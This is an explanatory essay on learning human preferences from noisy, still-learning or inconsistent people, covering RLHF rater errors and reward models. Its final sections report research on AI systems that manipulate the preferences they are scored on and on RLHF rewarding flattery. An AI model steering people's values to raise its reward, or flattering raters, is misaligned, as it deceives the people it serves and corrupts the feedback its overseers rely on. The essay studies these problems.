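He never finds out which of her choices were based on a mistake, but the mistaken ones make up a smaller and smaller part of the total. The proof puts a limit on how far his estimate of any option's value can be from the truth after t choices. With probability 1 − ε, it is roughly

(1/κ) × [(2/β) × √(2 ln(2AT/ε)/t) + f(t)/t]

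A is the number of options, T is the total number of choices, and f(t) is now an upper bound on the sum of Ruth's own errors about value. The square-root term allows for luck in which options she picked, and f(t)/t allows for her errors. Both terms shrink as t grows.

The limit gets looser as κ, the probability of the option she chooses least often, gets smaller. In the example κ is 0.27, and after 10,000 films the limit is about 0.4 with 95% probability. If there were another genre that she watched only 1% of the time, the limit would be more than 10, which is too loose to be useful because a gap of about 4 is enough to make a genre that rare. The guarantee also applies only after she has tried every option at least once, and only if the observer knows β. These conditions are reasonable for a choice between three genres but not between thousands of films.

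Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a converging learner has a better limit, which depends on the number of options but not on how rare the rarest option is. It would apply to predictions of how she would choose if she knew her own values, and to the losses of a helper who always gave her what he thought was her favourite. They haven't proved this, but a weaker version follows from what they did prove, because a helper who knows her values approximately won't give her something much worse than her favourite.

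Their proofs also assume that an option is equally good every time. It is an open question whether the results hold when some thrillers are better than others.

### When the helper affects what she learns

So far the observer has only watched, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a helper who also acts. (A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines.) Each evening Ruth asks for a film, but the helper can put on a different one. She sees which film it is and finds out how much she likes it, while he sees only what she asked for.

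If Ruth already knew what she liked and only made random slips, helping her would be easy. Her helper could always put on the genre she had asked for most often. With β = 1 and a gap of 1 in value between two genres, their total expected loss would be at most about 9, however many films they watched. On her own, she would lose an average of about 27 for every 100 films.

The same rule can fail badly if she is still learning. Chan and colleagues proved that when a learner always asks for whatever has been best so far, a helper who follows the rule can get stuck permanently on a worse option. Ruth had given up on a good restaurant, but her accidental visits there would eventually have corrected her mistake. A helper who treats those visits as slips and books her usual restaurant takes away her only chance of finding out that the other one is good.

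Chan and colleagues simulated learners who chose 50 times among four options, each of which gave 1 point or nothing. They trained a helper for each kind of learner and measured how many points the helper added.

| How the learner chooses | Helper trained for this learner | Helper trained for someone who knows what she likes but slips |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
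| Repeats a choice that paid, switches after one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Explores almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with the wrongly trained helper than with no help. The last learner had little to gain from any helper, and training wasn't perfect, so she lost some points even with the correctly trained one.

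The learner who switches options after every failure does badly on her own because she never settles on one. But she is the easiest to help, since the helper can tell from each request whether the last option succeeded. With help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. People who learn well alone are therefore not necessarily the easiest to help, because it matters more how much their choices reveal about what they have just experienced.

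In a variant where the helper could act before seeing a request, it learned to first give the learner a range of options, watch what she chose, and only then start choosing for her. It did not do this when trained for someone who already knew what she liked. Starting with a range of options seems a sensible way to treat Ruth in her first month with the streaming service, although Chan and colleagues didn't test any of this on real people. A helper that assumes the wrong way of learning can also do harm. The one trained for the near-optimal learner left four of the five learners worse off.

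### Learning from how she improves

A learner's improvement is evidence of what she wants. If she plays a move more often after some practice, she has presumably found that it leads to outcomes she values. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine a Frenchman watching a Japanese friend learn a board game whose rules nobody can explain to him. They ask whether he could work out the aim of the game and eventually play it better than she does.

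One approach is to assume that each time a learner revises her policy, she makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(value/α). The value is how well the action would turn out if she otherwise kept to her old policy, and α sets how much randomness she keeps. An observer who knows α, the old and new policies, and the effects of every action can work backwards to a reward function that may differ from hers but has the same best policy.

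In a small grid world, one revision raised the learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. A program trained on the inferred rewards scored 5.68, the highest score possible. The observer can therefore do much better than a helper who copies the learner, because the observer has learned her goal before she can achieve it well.

Jacq and colleagues also tested a more realistic version in which the observer saw only actions and the learner did not always improve in the assumed way. The observer outperformed the learner for three of four learning methods in the grid world, and in three of four simulated robot tasks. In the fourth robot task, which involved a hopping robot, the observer's final score was lower than the learner's starting score. The robot had often fallen over early in its training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer mistook falling over for one of the robot's goals.

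Later versions of this idea make different assumptions that are just as strong for a human learner. In the problem set out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the numbers that define the learner's policy after each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) instead requires the observer to know the learner's actions and her learning rate, which must be small. Nobody can measure such numbers for Ruth, and she may get worse at something before she gets better.

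### People who never finish learning

Both guarantees from Abdel Sadek and colleagues depend on Ruth eventually getting things right. She never will if her learning rate is constant and her learning noise persists. This is an inference from the learning rule described earlier, and none of these researchers tested it.

With the earlier numbers, the standard deviation of Ruth's estimate of a restaurant stays at 5.9 points out of 100, however many meals she has. Suppose one restaurant is worth 5 points more than another, and she keeps getting new evidence about both. If she always goes to the one she currently rates higher, she will pick the worse one about 27% of the time. She will keep losing an average of about 1.4 points a meal, so she is not a no-regret learner. A helper who copies her still loses hardly more than she does, but his average loss no longer shrinks.

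She isn't a converging learner either, because her estimates keep fluctuating. Suppose she follows the noisy-rational formula with a β of 0.2 per point. If she knew the true values, she would choose the better restaurant 73% of the time. With fluctuating estimates, she chooses it only about 66% of the time, so an observer who averages her choices will infer a gap of about 3.4 points instead of 5, however much data the observer collects.

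In this example the error is small, because he gets the order right and only underestimates how much she cares. A learner whose errors all go in the same direction is a bigger problem. Confirmation bias, for example, can make someone consistently choose one of two identical slot machines, so that her choices show a firm preference based on a false belief.

It may be more realistic to infer what a learner believes now. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover a learner's current estimates of the gaps between options, whether or not those estimates are true. They found that the method works while she is exploring but becomes unreliable once she settles on a favourite. For example, under the noisy-rational formula with β = 1, someone who chooses thrillers over comedies 99% of the time sees a gap of 4.6, and someone who does so 99.9% of the time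 sees a gap of 6.9, yet over 20 films the two will probably make identical choices. The method also needs good estimates of the learner's choice probabilities at each stage. In one test, Petriconi and colleagues got these from simulated learners who made at least 500 choices between updates, which no person does.

Nobody yet knows how far real people are from converging. People learn more slowly when their environment is stable, but their errors will fade only if the noise in their learning also shrinks.

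Researchers could measure this by paying people to choose repeatedly between a few options over several weeks. They would fix each option's average payoff in advance and regularly ask participants to estimate it. They would also repeat some sequences of payoffs exactly, to separate noise from bias. If the average error in participants' estimates levels off instead of falling towards zero, the level it reaches shows how far they are from the theorems' assumption. The researchers could then give an observer only the choices and compare the values he infers with the true payoffs. This comparison requires monetary payoffs, because nobody knows the true value of a thriller to Ruth.

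## What happens when inconsistent ratings are used to train AI models?

Suppose a company is building a budgeting assistant for people like Ruth, and pays thousands of raters to judge its answers. One question is "Can I afford to eat out tonight?" Answer A is short and says no. Answer B is longer and more encouraging, but gets her balance wrong.

RLHF uses such judgements in three steps. First, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.

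Second, developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. It is usually a language model that produces a number instead of text, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated. Developers fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the noisy-rational model for two options, with β set to 1. If 80% of raters pick A, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.39.

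Third, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant, because the scores are less reliable for unfamiliar answers. If training works perfectly,

final odds of A over B = original odds × exp(score gap / penalty weight)

If the assistant starts out equally likely to give A or B, a gap of 1.39 with a penalty weight of 0.1 makes A about a million times as likely as B after training. The trained assistant therefore almost always gives A, even though the raters were split 80 to 20.

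Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the assistant from the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the same formula.

### When errors cancel out

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, but 20% of all labels flip at random because people misread an answer or click the wrong button. A then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the labels. The score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Random flips can't reverse the order if they affect fewer than half the labels. In this example, though, the company needs nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure that raters prefer A.

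Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer are more dangerous. Suppose that on 20% of labels, raters only skim the answers and pick the longer one, B. The table compares the two kinds of error, using the same penalty weight and even starting odds.

| Raters who really prefer A | Errors | Labels for A | Score gap | Trained assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 80% | 1.39 | over 99.9% |
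| 80% | 20% random flips | 68% | 0.75 | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% pick the longer answer | 64% | 0.58 | 99.7% |
| 60% | None | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 60% | 20% random flips | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 60% | 20% pick the longer answer | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

Neither kind of error does much harm when most raters agree. But when raters are more evenly split, the same amount of skimming reverses the ranking, and collecting more labels only increases the reward model's confidence that B is better.

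Random flips are also more harmful if they are more common in some comparisons than in others. In the earlier example, Ruth rated Italian food carelessly and Indian food carefully, and an observer who assumed equal care got her ranking wrong.

### How inconsistent are real raters?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express a preference. They draw on a long tradition in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway.

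The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms contains their scores for how harmful requests to a chatbot are, both on a scale of about 100 points. In each dataset, they found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

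They then examined 44 inconsistent pairs from PRISM in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were identical, and sorted them into four types.

| Type of response | Pairs | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 from one person for the same reply to "Hello" | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
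| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that just repeated the question | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, but not yet settled | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for an answer agreeing with a political statement | Use for training |

A rater who has no opinion and picks at random may be a developer's smallest problem, because her labels dilute everyone else's without favouring either answer. The constructed preferences that Slovic described can do more damage if the same wording or layout pushes many raters in the same direction.

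The 44 pairs don't show how common any of these types is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also classified the pairs partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they labelled all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes.

The two headline percentages are even harder to interpret. In PRISM, the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the rater scored different answers, nearly always to the same prompt, and giving a better answer a higher score is not inconsistent. An appendix reports an inconsistency rate of about 55% for a much larger pool of PRISM pairs. The rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, as we would expect if differences between the answers caused much of the variation in scores.

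The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because 106 of the 240 judgements it counts as inconsistent are sensible. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In the 106 cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that both prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. For these pairs, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

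In two of the three pairs, the raters' inconsistency was mostly noise, and the differences largely cancelled out. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average moved only from 48 to 49. For two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, the average didn't change. For the reactor requests, the average fell from 80 to 65, so the differences tended in one direction.

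Even the reactor result is open to dispute. The version with the higher average was a question about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other was about how to maximise power output with the automatic shutdown suppressed. One researcher judged the two equivalent, but a careful rater could think the first sounds more like sabotage.

### Does filtering raters fix the labels?

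Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. However, this result depends on a different definition of inconsistency.

One study measured how much each rater's scores varied across all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm. It divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. Most raters' scores varied less within a theme than chance would predict, so the ratings do contain real information.

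Raters with below-average ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, and raters' ratios correlated with their average scores at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are also more lenient, so their inconsistency is not symmetric noise.

Another explanation is that strict raters' scores have less room to vary because they are close to the top of the scale. Someone whose scores average 95 out of 100 can't have a standard deviation above about 22, while someone who averages 60 could have one as high as 49. Comparing each rater with her own overall variation may not fully correct for this, because a strict rater's scores cluster near 100 only in the more harmful themes.

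The measure can also penalise good judgement. A rater who gives every privacy question 100 looks perfectly consistent, while one who separates dangerous questions from harmless ones looks inconsistent. Filtering raters by this measure would then favour strict ones, whether or not they judge better.

In an appendix, the researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent ones. Removing either half of the raters would probably change some verdicts, especially on prompts where opinion is almost evenly split.

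The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve the model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

### Consistent ratings can also mislead

Raters may agree about what they value and still understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each rater can give the same answer the same score every time, so repeating questions won't reveal the difference.

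Raters may also be wrong about what the AI system can do. Suppose the budgeting assistant could put Ruth's money in an ordinary savings account or manage a more complicated set of investments. The second plan may be better if the assistant is competent and much worse if it isn't. A rater who overestimates the assistant will consistently prefer a plan it can't carry out.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines what it would mean for raters' preferences to be rational in this situation. It proves a limit on how much worse such mistaken beliefs can make the trained policy, which depends on how far the raters' beliefs about the system are from the ideal ones. It also reports an experiment in which people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

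### When no single score fits

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't represent preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose the assistant has three suggestions for a spare $300: save it (A), take a cooking course (B) or have dinner with friends (C). Three raters rank them as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose three raters each have consistent preferences, but two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the French philosopher who described it in the 1780s. A cycle in pooled ratings therefore doesn't show that any rater made a mistake.

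In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use a cycle with the same numbers to explain why no reward model can fit it. A two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69. A would therefore have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. These gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any cycle of three scores must add up to 0.

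If raters compare each pair equally often, the reward model does best by giving all three suggestions the same score. This raises its log loss by only 0.06 per comparison, and it seems a fair summary of an evenly divided group. The result is worse if some comparisons are missing. If nobody compares A with C, the reward model will score A 1.39 higher than C and predict that 80% of raters prefer A, when only a third do.

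*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of possible answers grows. Cycles rule out a perfect reward model, but an imperfect one may still be useful. For example, a cycle among three bad answers does little harm if most raters prefer a fourth answer to all of them.

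A single score loses information even when there are no cycles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as, at best, a compression of preferences that have many dimensions and change over time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't reveal what kinds of rater are in a mixed group. Suppose half the raters in one group rank three suggestions A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both groups, but B is nobody's favourite in the first group and the favourite of half the raters in the second. A developer who sees one comparison from each rater can't tell the groups apart, but could if each rater ranked all three suggestions.

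Some proposed models compare pairs of answers directly instead of scoring each answer. These models can represent cycles, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ranking 10 answers takes 45 comparisons instead of 10 scores, and ranking 100 takes 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores.

In 2024, Munos and colleagues instead proposed treating training as a game between two players who each try to give the answer raters prefer. In the example, any fixed suggestion loses to another by two to one. If the assistant picks each suggestion a third of the time, no rival can beat it more than half the time. This is a reasonable way to treat a divided group, although Ruth might be puzzled if she asks again and gets different advice.

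Dong and colleagues' main result is that cycles also depend on which answers a reward model can distinguish. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and calculates a score from it. If saving and dinner with friends have the same embedding, they get the same score. This removes the cycle, but it also loses the information that most raters prefer one to the other.

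They prove that a reward model's log loss exceeds a perfect forecaster's by exactly the sum of two terms. The first measures the information that the embedding discards, and the second measures the part of the remaining preferences that no set of scores can represent. In the example, the total is 0.06 whether the embedding merges the two suggestions or keeps them apart.

In tests with ratings of jokes and sushi, richer embeddings reduced the first source of loss and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The extra detail isn't harmful in itself, because a reward model could ignore it and give the same scores as before. With ideal fitting, a richer embedding would therefore not increase the total loss. But it is hard to get close to the ideal fit in practice, and Dong and colleagues show that training the embedding and the scores together doesn't reliably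 find the best compromise.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

If some ratings are more reliable than others, a reward model could learn more from those. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests a way to do this by giving each comparison its own β:

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The threshold θ sets where the weight β starts to fall, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.95 for a choice that is 20% likely to be biased and 0.05 for one that is 80% likely.

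The experiment used about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. Simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After ordinary training with a fixed β, it did so only about 1.8% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer. This supports the earlier calculation that training can turn an error found in most of the labels into one the model makes almost every time.

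With a separate β for each comparison, the model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. With three biased labels for each correct one, the formula gives the correct answer the higher score only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. A fixed β, however low, could not have helped because it gives every label the same weight.

When the labels were evenly split, accuracy was 82.7% with the method and 47.9% with ordinary training. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one, accuracy with the method was still 53.5%. The method barely changed the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

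These results depend heavily on the judge. For the 21 biases the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved the model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to pick the wrong answer. When most of the ratings are wrong, much of the correct information must come from the judge, and it isn't clear how much the ratings add.

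The simulated errors were also unusually clear, because every question had a known correct answer. A judge can recognise the gambler's fallacy from the text. It is much harder to tell whether a rater who prefers a gentler answer about her savings is biased, and a judge that gives her choice less weight may be overruling a real preference.

### Asking the same question twice

Companies could measure noise more directly by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's questions, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They don't report results from trying it.

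Suppose that each rater has a fixed preference, and each of her labels flips with probability f. Her two answers to the same question agree with probability (1 − f)² + f². If raters agree with themselves 68% of the time, f is 0.2. The company can then work backwards from the 68% of labels that favour answer A:

true share = (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8

Noise-robust training methods make this correction while fitting the scores. They predict the labels expected after random flips, so the reward model recovers the original gap of 1.39 instead of 0.75.

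The correction works for a large group, but 20 repeats give only a rough estimate for one person. If a rater agrees with herself on 16 of them, her true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Excluding people on this basis would remove some careful raters who were unlucky.

The correction also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. A rater who always picks the longer answer agrees with herself every time, so repeating questions would make her look error-free. In the earlier example, skimming reduced the share of labels for A from 60% to 48%. If the company wrongly assumes that 20% of labels flipped at random, its correction will give 47%, which is even further from the true 60%. Swapping the order of the answers, or padding the shorter one without changing its content, would detect this kind of error better than repeating questions.

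Ghafouri and colleagues make a related objection to solving the problem with better noise models. A response with no opinion behind it contains no information, but one that depends on the wording may be informative if the wording stays the same, and treating both as noise ignores this difference.

### Training that copies human distortions

Other methods deliberately build human biases into training. In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, a training method based on prospect theory, which holds that people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) extended the idea to several other training methods.

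Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why *online* training, in which a model keeps producing new answers and getting them scored, usually works better than *offline* training on a fixed set of answers. They argue that online training better matches how people perceive the probabilities of a model's outputs. Many online methods also limit how far a probability can change in one step. Developers added these limits to keep training stable, but Liu and colleagues show that the limits also reproduce a distortion like the one in prospect theory.

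The humanline method makes two changes to ordinary training. It regularly updates the reference model, the earlier version that the model is compared with during training, and it sets different limits on how far probabilities can rise and fall. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that, in offline training, these changes raised the share of answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's from just over 15% to roughly 25%, about the same as with online training. In a mathematics test, a humanline model matched the 59% accuracy of standard online training while sampling new training problems 64 times less often.

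Liu and colleagues say they regularly found the match with online training in their experiments but cannot guarantee it. They also acknowledge that prospect theory is only one possible explanation. The mathematics result gives some reason to doubt that explanation, because those answers are either right or wrong and no rater's perception is involved. In the other test, a reward model scored the answers, not people.

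Humanline may well be a cheaper way to train, but these tests don't show that it extracts better information from inconsistent ratings. Its aim is also nearly the opposite of giving biased ratings less weight. If raters overestimate the chance of a rare disaster, down-weighting their ratings is meant to remove that error from the training signal, while humanline is based on the assumption that training should reflect the way people see probabilities.

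## What should an AI system aim at when preferences are unstable or shaped by the system itself?

Suppose Ruth has used a budgeting assistant for a year. It often suggested restaurants, and she now enjoys eating out more than she used to. If developers infer her preferences from her recent choices, they will find preferences that their product helped create.

Most of the methods described so far try to infer preferences that people already have. Choosing something can change how much a person likes it, but the effect of one choice seems to be small. An AI system that advises someone every day has many more chances to change their preferences.

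### Do AI systems change people's judgements?

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

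The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were also noisy. People were right only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, of which 53% were "sad", it called every set sad, because it could do no better than always give the more common answer. RLHF does something similar when it turns a split among raters into near certainty.

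Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They did so in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's, also shifted, from 51% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. The average was 56.3%, and the difference from judging alone was large by psychologists' conventions (d = 0.84).

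When the advice came from other people, there was no significant change. Two more groups of 50 were misled about who was advising them. Among those who thought the classifier's answers came from a person, the share of "sad" responses rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. Among those who thought a person's answers came from an AI system, it rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. So both the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to matter. However, the human advisers had a bias of about 5 points and the classifier had one of about 15, so we can't conclude that people would resist an equally biased person.

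In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, working with three simple programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made random errors that were just as large on average. Only the biased program shifted people's own estimates, from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 (d = 0.28). In a follow-up, 50 people who used only the biased program for five blocks developed an average bias of 5 points (d = 0.72). The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

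The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers prompted it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. In a task where 100 participants picked the most likely financial manager from groups of six faces, they chose a White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns went from 28% to 27% (d = 0.46 for the difference between the groups).

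These experiments followed the loop only once, from people to an AI system and back to other people. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but showing one would require training a new classifier on the second group's answers and repeating the process. They also didn't test whether the effects last. People working alone in the face experiment tended to lose their initial bias with practice, and nobody has measured whether this correction would outweigh the amplification over many rounds.

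### Later evidence for and against

I know of no direct independent replication of this result, but several later studies are relevant. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes a large experiment with simulated AI recommendations that either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes. People's decisions moved strongly towards both kinds of recommendation, so an AI system can reverse a bias as well as amplify one. But the researchers compared decisions made with and without recommendations, so people may have followed the advice without learning anything from it.

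*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* studied what happens when people stop receiving AI advice. Participants classified tissue samples with the help of a program that was always wrong about one kind of sample, then continued without it. In earlier research, people had kept making the program's mistakes. Warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced this effect. The test without AI included only five samples of the kind the program got wrong, so it provides little evidence about what happens over weeks or months.

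How much people absorb from an AI system also depends on how easy it is to disagree with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Developers use checked data like this to train new models, so errors the checkers miss can end up in those models.

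Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that biases compound in this way from one generation of models to the next. They cite hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. These experiments support one step in the process, that people adopt a system's bias, but the claim that the whole process amplifies bias still rests mostly on argument.

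There is also some evidence against it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlation between the two was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. If forecasters were absorbing the models' errors, we would expect the correlation to stay high. Forecasters may have learned to correct for those errors, though the questions may also have changed. People who make forecasts as a hobby are probably more careful with AI advice than most.

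### A reward that the system can move

In the usual model of an AI agent, actions change the world but not the reward function that scores the results. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let actions also change a person's "cognitive state", which is everything that affects how she would rate an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function.

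Suppose it is the end of June, and Ruth's assistant can steer her spare $300 each month towards saving, cooking for friends or eating out. She was worried about money in January, but now she misses her friends. If the assistant steers her to restaurants for a month, she will become keen on eating out and stay keen until December. The table shows how much she values a month of each option.

| | Save | Cook for friends | Eat out |
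|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth in January | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ruth in June | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ruth in December, if she becomes an enthusiast | 1 | 3 | 8 |

All three rank the options differently, so the assistant's best plan for the next six months depends on whose values it maximises.

| Values the assistant maximises | Best plan | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| January's | Save every month | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| June's | Cook for friends every month | 6 × 5 = 30 |
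| Those she holds at the start of each month | Eat out every month | 3 + 5 × 8 = 43 |
| Those she ends up with, applied to all six months | Eat out every month | 6 × 8 = 48 |

If each month is scored by the values Ruth holds at the time, the assistant does best by changing those values. This scoring seems respectful, since she is the one living through each month. But by choosing restaurants over cooking, the assistant loses 2 points in the first month and then gains 3 points every month after, because enthusiasts are easier to please. Nobody has to program it to manipulate her, because it learns to exploit her reactions like any other part of its environment.

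Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions, where the system can permanently change the person from one to the other. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that maximises scores as they come in will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. They argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

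A short planning horizon removes some of these incentives. If Ruth's assistant looked only one month ahead, it would suggest cooking. But a short horizon can create other problems. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and a system with a short horizon would not count that loss. YouTube's developers explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Judging everything by Ruth's final values is worse, because the assistant then has an incentive to change her even with only one month left. According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary RLHF resembles this. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI replies made people less willing to repair conflicts with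 others and more trusting of the AI. People also preferred these replies, so training on their ratings would encourage more flattery.

Fixing the reward function at the start can lock people into their current views, although it seems safer because the system then gains nothing by changing it. A therapy chatbot that maximises a patient's initial preferences may encourage the unhealthy habits of thought he already had. Fixing the reward function also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he knows it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet, and he then hates his life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his life is going well by his original values.

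Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found none that avoids both bad influence and extreme caution. The most cautious one allows a plan only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as having no assistant. If Ruth would cook for friends without the assistant, at least one version of her likes any other plan less, so the assistant can only leave her alone.

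These examples are deliberately simple, and adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same in June as in December. Much of what looks like a change in preferences may be a change in beliefs. If Ruth finds out that she earns more than she thought, she may start eating out even though she values it no more than before. The model covers both cases, so anyone who uses it still has to decide which changes to count.

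### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

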